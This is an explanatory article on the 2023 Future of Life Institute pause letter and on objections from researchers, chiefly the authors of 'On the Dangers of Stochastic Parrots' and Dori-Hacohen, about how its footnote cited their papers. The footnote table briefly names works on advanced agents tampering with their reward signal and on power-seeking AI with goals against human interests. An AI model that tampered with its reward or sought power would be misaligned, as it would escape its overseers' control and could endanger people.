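# Researchers' objections to how the 2023 AI pause letter cited their work

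## The pause letter, its drafting and its footnotes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the pause letter), which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most capable systems for at least six months. It received tens of thousands of signatures, including those of Elon Musk and several of the best-known researchers in the field. A footnote listed twelve books and papers in support of the letter's first sentence, which was about the dangers of AI. Within days, researchers who had written two of the papers objected in public, some to the letter as a whole and some to its use of their work.

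Accounts of the dispute tend to conflate three questions: whether FLI was right to ask for a pause, whether its citations were accurate, and whether the people it cited agreed with it. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A letter can cite a paper accurately even if the paper's author detests the letter, and its proposal can be sensible even if one of its footnotes is careless.

### What FLI asked for

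The central demand in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. OpenAI had released it only days before the letter's date. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

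The letter then set out a longer programme for governments, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. The web version of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* links to a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, that FLI added on 12 April.

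The letter's key term was vague, and reporters and critics quickly noticed. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not explained how to measure a model's "power" or how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of one of the cited papers, made the same complaint about "more powerful than GPT-4" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, which it did not name. It also conceded that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

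FLI gave its reasons for a pause in four rhetorical questions, which covered machines flooding information channels with propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. The last two are what researchers call existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Propaganda and job losses could occur without such a catastrophe and without machines smarter than people. The footnote contains the same mixture of concerns.

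### Who wrote it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, is a Turing Prize winner, and Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president, told Reuters that Musk, one of these signatories, had no role in the drafting.

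Russell and Tegmark each wrote one of the twelve works in the footnote. FLI therefore had at least one cited author among its advisers and another at its head, although it has not specified what Tegmark contributed to the text. Neither the FAQ nor that week's press reports indicate that FLI consulted the authors who later objected or told them in advance that it would cite them. This is only weak evidence that it did neither, because FLI introduced its list of experts with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. FLI also did not name the NGO heads, and one cited author, Dan Hendrycks, directs an NGO, the Center for AI Safety.

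### The opening sentence

The letter begins: "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". FLI then gave two grounds for the statement, "extensive research" and the acknowledgement of leading AI laboratories, with a footnote for each. Footnote 1, the subject of the dispute, belongs to the research. The sentence as a whole makes three claims that a reader can check separately against the works in the note:

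1. Its subject is AI with human-competitive intelligence.
2. AI of that kind can pose profound risks to society and humanity.
3. Extensive research shows that it can.

Most of the trouble comes from the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which FLI never defined. It seems to mean AI that performs about as well as people across general tasks. In the letter's next paragraph, FLI wrote that contemporary systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In its FAQ, it went a little further, describing current systems as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" and reserving the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that could compete with humanity's best at almost any task. In this sense, GPT-4 is human-competitive or nearly so, and research on the harms of large language models can be relevant to the sentence. But a reader who takes the phrase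 to mean a machine with intelligence comparable to a person's would have excluded the GPT-4 of 2023, and would regard a paper about language models as evidence about something else. Emily Bender, lead author of the first paper in the note, read the phrase in this second way. In her view, as reported in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, her research concerned existing language models and the letter concerned hypothetical future AI.

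The claim about risk is much easier to support than the claim about research. "Can" requires only a possibility, "profound" has no stated threshold, and "society and humanity" is broad enough to cover both election propaganda and extinction. But the letter also says that research has "shown" the risk, which is a stronger word than "argued". A philosopher can argue well that machines which do not yet exist would be dangerous without having shown it in the way a measurement shows something. However, "extensive research" describes a body of work, so no single item has to support the whole sentence. FLI could have used the note to say which work supported which part, but it gave an alphabetical list without comments or references to particular passages in the books.

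| Work | Year in the note | Kind of work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | 2021 | Conference paper | Risks of building ever larger language models |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2016 | Book | Machines that surpass human intelligence, and how to control them |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* | 2022 | Conference paper | Ways in which present-day AI could add to existential risk |
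| Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2022 | Preprint | Whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe |
| Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | Book | Efforts to make machine learning reflect human values |
| Cohen and colleagues, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* | 2022 | Journal article | Why advanced agents might tamper with their own reward signal |
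| Eloundou and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs* | 2023 | Preprint | Which jobs large language models could affect |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | 2022 | Preprint | How researchers can assess their work's effect on existential risk |
| Ngo, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | 2022 | Preprint | How training could produce AI whose goals conflict with human interests |
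| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Book | The problem of controlling highly capable AI |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Book | The long-run future of humanity alongside AI |
| Weidinger and colleagues, *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* | 2021 | Preprint | A catalogue of harms from language models |

"Shmitchell" is Margaret Mitchell. FLI cited the five preprints as their authors had posted them online; the one on jobs had been public for less than a month. Four of the twelve works (those by Bender, Bucknall, Eloundou and Weidinger and their co-authors) deal with language models or with AI already in use or close to it. Seven deal mainly with systems more capable than any that existed in March 2023, and Christian's book covers both. A sentence about "human-competitive" AI therefore had to cover two rather different literatures.

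The other four footnotes are shorter and simpler. Footnote 2 cites press interviews with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to support the statement that top laboratories acknowledge the risks. Footnote 3 cites a Microsoft study of GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical report on the model to support the claim that current systems are becoming human-competitive. Footnote 4 cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as precedent for the proposed safety standard. Footnote 5 gives examples of technologies on which society has "hit pause", including human cloning and eugenics. FLI briefly explained why it cited the examples in footnotes 4 and 5, but not why it cited the twelve works in footnote 1.

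### AI ethics and AI safety

The works in the table come from two loosely defined areas of research. AI ethics research focuses on harms AI already causes, such as bias, worker exploitation, misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. In an August 2023 opinion article for *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender argued that good research of this kind, including social science, would keep attention on not using the technology to hurt people. AI safety research focuses on making AI reliable and controllable, and much of it concerns catastrophes that more capable systems might cause.

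The labels overlap and are a poor guide to where any one person stood on the pause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote about present-day AI and existential risk in one paper. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among its concerns, and described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive challenges". The letter's critics objected to the priorities they saw in it, as its boldest demand concerned systems that nobody had yet trained, but they did not dispute that one could care about both.

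### From 22 March to early April

- 22 March 2023: the date that FLI put on the letter.
- 28 March: the letter reaches the public. Vice gives this Tuesday as the day of publication, and Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* counted more than 1,100 signatures by that night.
- 29 March: Kahn reports on the letter and, in an update the same day, adds objections from Bender and from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Bengio defends the six-month break at a press conference.
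- 31 March: FLI publishes its FAQ. The authors of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* issue a joint statement. Reuters reports that experts are disowning a campaign that cites their research.
- 5 April: a syndicated copy of the Reuters report, by now with a correction about FLI's funding, goes online.

The six-day gap between 22 and 28 March comes from an embargo, an agreement not to publicise a text before a set time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that somebody had shared the embargoed letter on social media before its staff were ready to check signatures. As a result, false names got onto the list. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that two of them, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, were near the top before the embargo lifted. FLI has kept to the earlier date. In *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary piece, FLI director Aguirre (2024) counts the year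 from 22 March. The text was probably finished on 22 March and shared early on 28 March, though FLI's account does not confirm this.

Signature counts from that week vary just as much. Reuters put the total at more than 1,800 on Friday 31 March, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000 on the same day. They were probably counting different things, since FLI had stopped adding names to the public list until its checks caught up but kept collecting them. By 5 May FLI's figure was 27,565, lower than the March newsletter's, presumably because the checks had removed some names.

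The objections spread quickly from Twitter to the press. On 31 March, The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) reported the charge that the letter misrepresented an academic paper. Bender dates the joint statement to the same day in *Media*, a list of her public writing. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it.

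Reuters corrected its description of the Musk Foundation's funding of FLI. The original wording, which survives in Aaj News' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), called the foundation FLI's primary funder. The copy updated on 5 April (Coulter, 2023), which has the same title, includes a notice that the foundation is "a major, not the primary donor". The corrected wording is safer. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives the foundation's 2021 contribution as €3,531,696 and calls it FLI's largest listed donor, but the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a large unconditional gift that year, as the largest donor "by far". Both can be true if the list PC Gamer relied on left out Buterin's gift. Musk's share of the funding may affect how far a reader trusts FLI's motives,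 but it has no bearing on whether the twelve works support the sentence.

Reuters counted four experts who had "expressed concern" after FLI cited them, and it named Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Shiri Dori-Hacohen as critics. Mitchell, Gebru and Bender co-wrote one paper, so the four represent two of the twelve works. Angelina McMillan-Major, the paper's remaining author, signed the joint statement, bringing the number of objectors to five. Reuters also quoted Hendrycks, who stood by the letter, and Tegmark, who said that FLI claimed the cited authors' agreement with one sentence only.

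## "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and its authors' response

Four of the five objectors had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," the first work in footnote 1's alphabetical list. The paper was already well known, partly for its argument and partly because two of its authors had left Google in a dispute over it. Whether FLI misused the paper depends on its contents, which cover much more than the famous phrase in its title.

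### The case against ever larger models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether a language model can be too big. Research groups were then competing to build larger models and judging progress by scores on shared tests. Size meant both the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training text. BERT, a Google model that the paper dates to 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text. Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. The authors doubted that anyone had thought hard enough about the risks of continuing to build larger models. Bender explained in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) that they surveyed and combined research from a broad range of fields. They ran no experiments of their own.

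"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the energy and money needed to train large language models. One estimate put the emissions from training a large model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it overstates the emissions from an ordinary training run. Training a basic version of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. The gains from more computing could be tiny. In English-to-German translation, raising the standard quality score by 0.1 cost about $150,000. Bender and colleagues were especially concerned about who would be harmed. Climate change affects people in the Maldives and in flooded parts of Sudan early and severely, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High costs also keep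 poorer research groups out of the field.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also found that huge collections of web pages underrepresent many people, because the range of voices narrows at every step. Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-4, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off the big sites. Developers then filter the remaining text. For one widely used collection, they removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which excluded pornography but also pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves.

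A model trained on the remaining text picks up its prejudices. Earlier researchers had found that BERT associated mentions of disability with negative words, and that GPT-3 could turn harmless prompts into abusive text. Retraining is expensive, so a model may also preserve attitudes that society has since abandoned, a problem the authors called "value-lock". They doubted that testing could catch all of these problems, because automatic toxicity detectors have biases of their own and testers have to know in advance which groups to check for.

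Bender and colleagues also warned of "documentation debt", an idea that others had already applied to computer code. They used it for datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, nobody can work out why a model behaves badly or hold its makers to account. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect no more text than the budget covers, a standard that most large datasets of the time would not have met.

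### What "stochastic parrot" means

The later part of the paper discusses how people interpret a model's output. A model learns to predict words from text, which contains the form of language (the words and their order) but not what the words are about or what the writers wanted to communicate. Bender and colleagues concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place", even though the models were scoring well on tests of understanding. Their theoretical reason was that a language pairs forms with meanings, and the models receive only forms. Their experimental reason was that the models had been relying on accidental clues in the test questions, which researchers showed by removing those clues.

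"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's output reads as if somebody meant it because readers supply the meaning. People understand language by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and a parrot can repeat a sentence without meaning anything by it.

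Many of the harms in the paper follow from this mistake by readers. Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with invented sympathisers, making a potential recruit feel surrounded by people who agree. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. In longer passages, a fluent translation can hide the clues that would alert a reader to an error. Some other harms don't require a deceived reader. A biased model can work unseen inside software that sorts people's applications or posts, and an attacker can extract personal details from the training text, more easily from larger models than from smaller ones. The paper also raises concerns about accountability throughout, because synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation answering for it.

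The paper's recommendations are aimed more at researchers than at governments. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before starting a project, choose training text carefully, and identify the people a system might hurt. They suggested "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They also wanted more work on methods that do not need endless data. They did not propose a moratorium. On watermarking and regulation, they only asked whether developers could mark synthetic text so that others could detect it, and whether policy could regulate how people use the models.

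The conclusion of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" goes further than the rest of the paper and is closest in tone to the pause letter. The authors wrote that applications that aim to "believably mimic humans" bring a "risk of extreme harms". They called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", where researchers must understand the consequences well enough to prevent foreseeable harm.

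### The departures from Google

Gebru and Mitchell worked on AI ethics at Google when they helped write the paper in 2020. According to Rolling Stone India, the company asked Gebru and her Google colleagues to take their names off it, though Google gives a different account. Gebru's employment ended on 2 December 2020. She says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper had not met the company's standard for publication and that Gebru had threatened to resign. On 4 December, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest, and that the exact sequence of events was still unclear. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, according to Bender's (2022) talk slides.

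Because of the dispute, Mitchell appears on the title page as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender also credits three people whose names are missing from it, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, which is probably why the 2023 statement came from the "listed authors". *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, a TechCrunch article, wrongly described all four listed authors as known for being pushed out of Google and as working together at DAIR. Bender was a professor at the University of Washington, McMillan-Major had been a doctoral student there when the paper came out, and Mitchell worked at the AI company Hugging Face.

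### How well the paper fits the opening sentence

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives good support to one of the three claims in the letter's opening sentence, the warning about risk. It describes increased discrimination, extremist violence, wrongful arrest and environmental damage, and it uses the word "extreme". It does not mention human extinction or machines escaping control, but neither does the letter's sentence. A reader could reasonably dispute whether the harms in the paper are "profound".

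The phrase about extensive research is also fairly well supported, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a literature review that cites dozens of measurements of bias, toxicity, energy use and leaked data. However, its evidence covers models only up to early 2021, and much of it consists of plausible accounts of how harm could happen rather than records of actual harm. For example, researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write posts for an extremist message board, but the paper reports no group that had used the model to recruit anyone.

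Bender and colleagues denied that language models understand language at all, so they could hardly accept FLI's description of such models as having "human-competitive intelligence". Whether that makes the citation wrong depends on how FLI used the phrase. If it is only a label for systems like GPT-4, the paper is relevant evidence whatever its authors think of the label. A doctor who shows that a "miracle cure" poisons patients gives everyone a reason to avoid it without conceding that it cures anything. FLI's own description of the systems of March 2023 allows the phrase to be read as a label.

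But most readers would probably take the sentence to mean that AI is dangerous because it rivals human intelligence. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models are not intelligent in the relevant sense, and that much of the danger comes from people who credit them with an understanding they lack. FLI could have cited the paper for the plainer claim that large language models can cause serious harm. Language models have become far more capable since, which matters for whether the paper was right about understanding but not for whether FLI represented it accurately.

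### The joint statement of 31 March

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in their joint statement on DAIR's website, first supported several of the letter's recommendations, including provenance systems (records of where a piece of media came from) and watermarking, and wrote that they had proposed such things in 2021. This slightly overstates their earlier position on watermarking, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had only asked whether it was possible. They also agreed with FLI that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make them either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems.

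They wrote that the letter's good recommendations "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their view, its talk of "powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence" exaggerates what the systems can do and encourages people to trust them uncritically. They attributed this emphasis to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that neglects the harm AI does today. They identified FLI as a longtermist organisation and said they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed its letter.

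Gebru and colleagues accused FLI of addressing none of the ongoing harms, and named three: the exploitation of workers together with "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The charge is fair on the first, since the letter does not mention the low-paid workers who label data and screen disturbing material, or the artists and writers whose work goes into training sets. It is too strong on synthetic media, since FLI had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and had proposed the watermarking that Gebru and colleagues praised in their statement. The letter also touches on concentrated power, but only in its remark about tech leaders. FLI acknowledged present harms more fully in its FAQ, which it published on the same day as the statement.

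Accountability is the strongest link between the statement and the 2021 paper. The four wrote that talk of AI causing disruption treats the software as the agent, when responsibility belongs to the companies that build it. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media clearly, and answer for what their products generate. They rejected the letter's suggestion that society would need time to adapt. In the English text that PC Gamer reproduced, they described the race to build larger systems as "not a preordained path" but "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They also objected to footnote 5, where FLI had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and pointed out that eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century and continues to do so.

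### Who objected to the citation

The four mentioned their paper twice in the statement, once in connection with the recommendations they shared with FLI and once for its warning about exaggerated language. They did not complain there that FLI had misused the paper, though Bender and Gebru had separately complained about the citation earlier.

Bender objected on Twitter on 29 March, contrasting the language models in her paper with the letter's hypothetical AI. Vice summarised this as a charge that the letter "misuses her research". She added that the risks she and her co-authors had described were "never" about AI that was too powerful, but about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem. This is an accurate account of the 2021 paper. She was also objecting to the one sentence in the letter that, according to Tegmark,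 FLI was claiming the cited authors endorsed.

Gebru went further on 30 March. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", she wrote in a tweet reproduced by ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*. She said one of the paper's main points was that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" are among the biggest harms of large language models. Both of her statements are a stretch. Bender and colleagues did warn that hype can mislead the public and researchers, and asked for care in describing what models can do, but they gave much more space to biased data and to readers who mistake synthetic text for somebody's words. "The opposite" fits only the letter's description of AI, because the paper and the letter's sentence citing it agree that these systems can do serious harm.

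Mitchell's published remarks contain no comparable complaint. She told Reuters that FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so promoted priorities and a story about AI that benefit its supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Both remarks concern the letter's assumptions and priorities, and she could have made them even if FLI had never cited her. McMillan-Major seems to have commented only through the joint statement. There is no record of either accusing FLI of misrepresenting the paper, though both may have been unhappy with the citation, since they signed the statement, which treats "human-competitive intelligence" as hype.

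All four objected to the letter's framing and priorities, and two of them also objected to the citation. Bender and Gebru mixed the two complaints, which made it easy for reporters to do the same. Some of their criticisms had no bearing on whether FLI had read their paper correctly. Gebru also wrote on Twitter that it was ironic to call for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 while ignoring the problems with GPT-4 itself. Bender, in an interview for Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), called talk of AI taking over the world "a large distraction and a sales technique", because a company whose product might end the world appears to have built something extraordinary. She was more worried about the "pollution of our information ecosystem" by text that looks reliable but isn't, and about the lack of any rule requiring companies to watermark it.

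Press accounts often blurred the difference between criticizing the letter and objecting to how it cited the paper. Reuters ran a headline in which experts "disown" a campaign "citing their research", which suggests that Mitchell objected to the citation, although nothing she told the agency was about it. Fox Business noted that FLI had cited the paper for the letter's opening line, "but the researchers say the letter is spreading 'AI hype'". The "but" makes a criticism of the letter look like a correction of the footnote. An agency story on NDTV attributed the charge of misrepresentation to "critics" in general, although the author it quoted making that charge was Gebru.

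Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* attributed the paper's lack of concern about "too powerful AI" to language models' inability to be self-aware. The 2021 paper discusses understanding and communicative intent, and makes no argument about self-awareness. The joint statement is also slightly imprecise. It says the paper noted that inflated language makes people believe in "a sentient being" behind synthetic media, but the paper discusses readers who find meaning and intent where there is none.

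### The race to larger models

FLI had a better case for citing the paper than Gebru's word "opposite" suggests, because FLI and Bender and colleagues all wanted AI developers to slow down. FLI's letter called for a step back from the "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Two years earlier, Bender and colleagues had criticised "the rush for ever larger LMs" (language models) and described their advice to the field as backing off "from the path of ever larger LMs". They also wanted researchers to plan and assess risks before building anything, and a pause would have given laboratories time to do so.

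The letter also resembled Gebru and Mitchell's later writing. In a June 2022 article quoted in AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022), they complained of a race to deploy "larger and larger models without sufficient guardrails", regulation or understanding of how they work. Nine months later, FLI described laboratories racing to deploy systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". In her thread on the letter, Bender agreed that AI laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" and pointed out that she and her co-authors had already criticised the rush to larger models in 2020.

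Gebru and her colleagues wanted much of what a pause would have delivered, but for different reasons, and those reasons affect the remedy. Halting training of the next model while leaving GPT-4 in use makes sense if the danger lies in the next model's abilities, but a six-month halt leaves most of the danger untouched if it lies in how companies gather data, treat workers and release unlabelled text. This is why they would not accept that the only choice is "how fast to run". Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called the criticisms of the letter "good and necessary" but still backed a brief halt to larger models, as a minor request given the pace of change.

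"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and the letter both warn about a race, but this shared concern supports the letter's proposal more than its citation of the paper. FLI attached the citation to a sentence about the risks of human-competitive AI. The later sentence about stepping back from the race to ever-larger models matches the paper's argument far more closely, but it has no footnote.

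## The paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on present-day AI

The fifth objector, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, is a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut who studies misinformation and other threats to online information. FLI had cited a paper she wrote with Benjamin Bucknall, who worked on it as a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Press reports grouped her with Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, and she shared their worry about harms from existing systems. But her paper with Bucknall was about existential risk, which the other four regarded as a distraction.

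### Risks and risk factors

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that existing AI systems could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Their position paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, was written for a conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford in August 2022. They began by noting that researchers who studied existential risk from AI mostly assumed a machine with at least human-level general intelligence, while those who studied the harms of existing systems rarely asked whether those systems could contribute to such a catastrophe.

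Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took their main definitions from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's definition of existential risk covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. An existential risk factor is an event or condition that makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war itself, but the countries fighting it could use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

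A risk factor makes a catastrophe that has some other cause more likely. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century is 2%, and widespread misinformation raises it to 3%. Misinformation would then add a percentage point of existential risk, even though it could never end civilisation by itself. These numbers are illustrative, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate the size of any effect.

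Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen used "near-term" AI to mean systems that already existed or that somebody was building with a clear path to deployment. They defined "long-term" AI as having at least human-level general intelligence. They wanted to know how much danger remains if nobody ever builds the long-term kind.

### Effects on power and information

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen sorted the effects of AI into two groups, one of which concerns power. Rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, could turn into an AI arms race in which governments neglect safety, invest in autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. The mere belief that a race is under way could help start one. Large technology companies can resist governments that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and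 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Face recognition and other automated surveillance give governments more power over their citizens. If surveillance kept a repressive regime in place permanently, that would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

The other group concerns information, both what people read and believe and how well states can protect their secrets. AI helps attackers design cyberattacks and helps defenders detect them, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leaned towards the view that attackers gain more. They treated cyberattacks as another source of tension between states, not as a separate route to catastrophe.

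A diagram in the paper connects these effects to the catastrophes they might contribute to. Each coloured line stands for a mechanism:

| Mechanism | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Risk from AGI with harmful goals; diversion of resources from other risks |
| War between great powers | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
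| Malicious use of AI | AI systems directly | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Carbon emissions from training | AI systems directly | Climate change |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Risk of a lasting repressive regime |
| Corporate lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Political decision-making |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Political decision-making; pandemics; climate change |

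Some of these lines are much more convincing than others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put the emissions from training one language model at 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. This appears to be the inflated estimate that Bender and colleagues used, rounded up, and even if it were correct, one model's emissions would be negligible on a world scale. The link between an arms race and nuclear war is more plausible, because tension between nuclear powers is dangerous whatever causes it.

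Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also used the diagram to compare the effects. They judged relations between states the most important because tensions there bear on five of the six sources of risk they had identified. Surveillance concerned them less because, in the diagram, it leads only to repressive regimes. They admitted that counting lines is a crude method, since one line can represent a larger danger than several others together, and called such deductions "speculative at best". They also set aside the ways in which AI might help people prevent or survive the same catastrophes, so the diagram doesn't establish that AI increases existential risk on balance, even if every line in it is real.

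### From a news feed to a pandemic

The path from social media to pandemics is among the most fully argued in the paper, though its steps are spread over several sections. It starts with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or search results each user sees. Social media companies make their money from advertising, so they tune this software to keep people on the site and reacting to its content.

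Emotionally charged posts, often angry ones, hold attention well, so the software promotes them. It also gives people more of what they already like, which strengthens their existing beliefs. The company can cause both effects without intending to, just by rewarding the software for engagement.

As groups of users move apart, false information spreads more easily among them and drives them further apart. Propagandists can exploit this. During its 2016 campaigns, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to assemble large groups of like-minded users, then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.

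Containing a dangerous virus requires millions of people to quarantine, wear masks and accept vaccines, and they are more likely to do so if they trust the authorities who ask them to. False claims about the disease or the vaccine directly weaken this cooperation. Polarisation also weakens the response more slowly, through politics, because divided voters elect representatives who won't compromise, and legislatures then struggle to pass the measures needed in a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed to the waves of misinformation and anti-vaccination conspiracy theories during COVID-19, much of it on social media. If AI weakened the response to a far deadlier virus in the same way, civilisation might not recover from an outbreak that people could have contained, even though AI had no part in creating the virus.

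The whole path is plausible, but only the early part of it rests on observation. Researchers have documented the disinformation campaigns and the way companies optimise for engagement. It is less certain how far recommender systems are to blame for polarisation, and the paper says only that social media and its AI "arguably" drove the breakdown of shared understanding in the United States and elsewhere. COVID-19 shows that misinformation can accompany a pandemic, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered no estimate of how many infections or deaths the misinformation caused. The last step concerns a disease that does not yet exist.

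No step on this path requires a machine that thinks like a person. A recommender system only has to predict what somebody will look at next.

### A bridge between two fields

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted researchers to worry about present harms as well as existential risk. They wrote of the risks from human-level AI that they "do not deny that some such risks are valid and deserve attention". They called the growing concern about the harms of existing systems "long overdue and highly merited". They intended their paper as "a bridge connecting two seemingly distinct areas of study", one of several attempts to join the fields.

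Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew on much of the same literature as FLI. They reported, without disputing it, Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that AI with harmful goals causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century. Their bibliography includes four of the other works in footnote 1, those by Bostrom, Russell, Christian and Carlsmith. In an earlier presentation, *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor* (2022), they summarised their thesis as saying that AI "could also potentially increase existential risk in the near-term" without reaching AGI. As the word "also" indicates, they were adding a danger to the usual list without removing any others.

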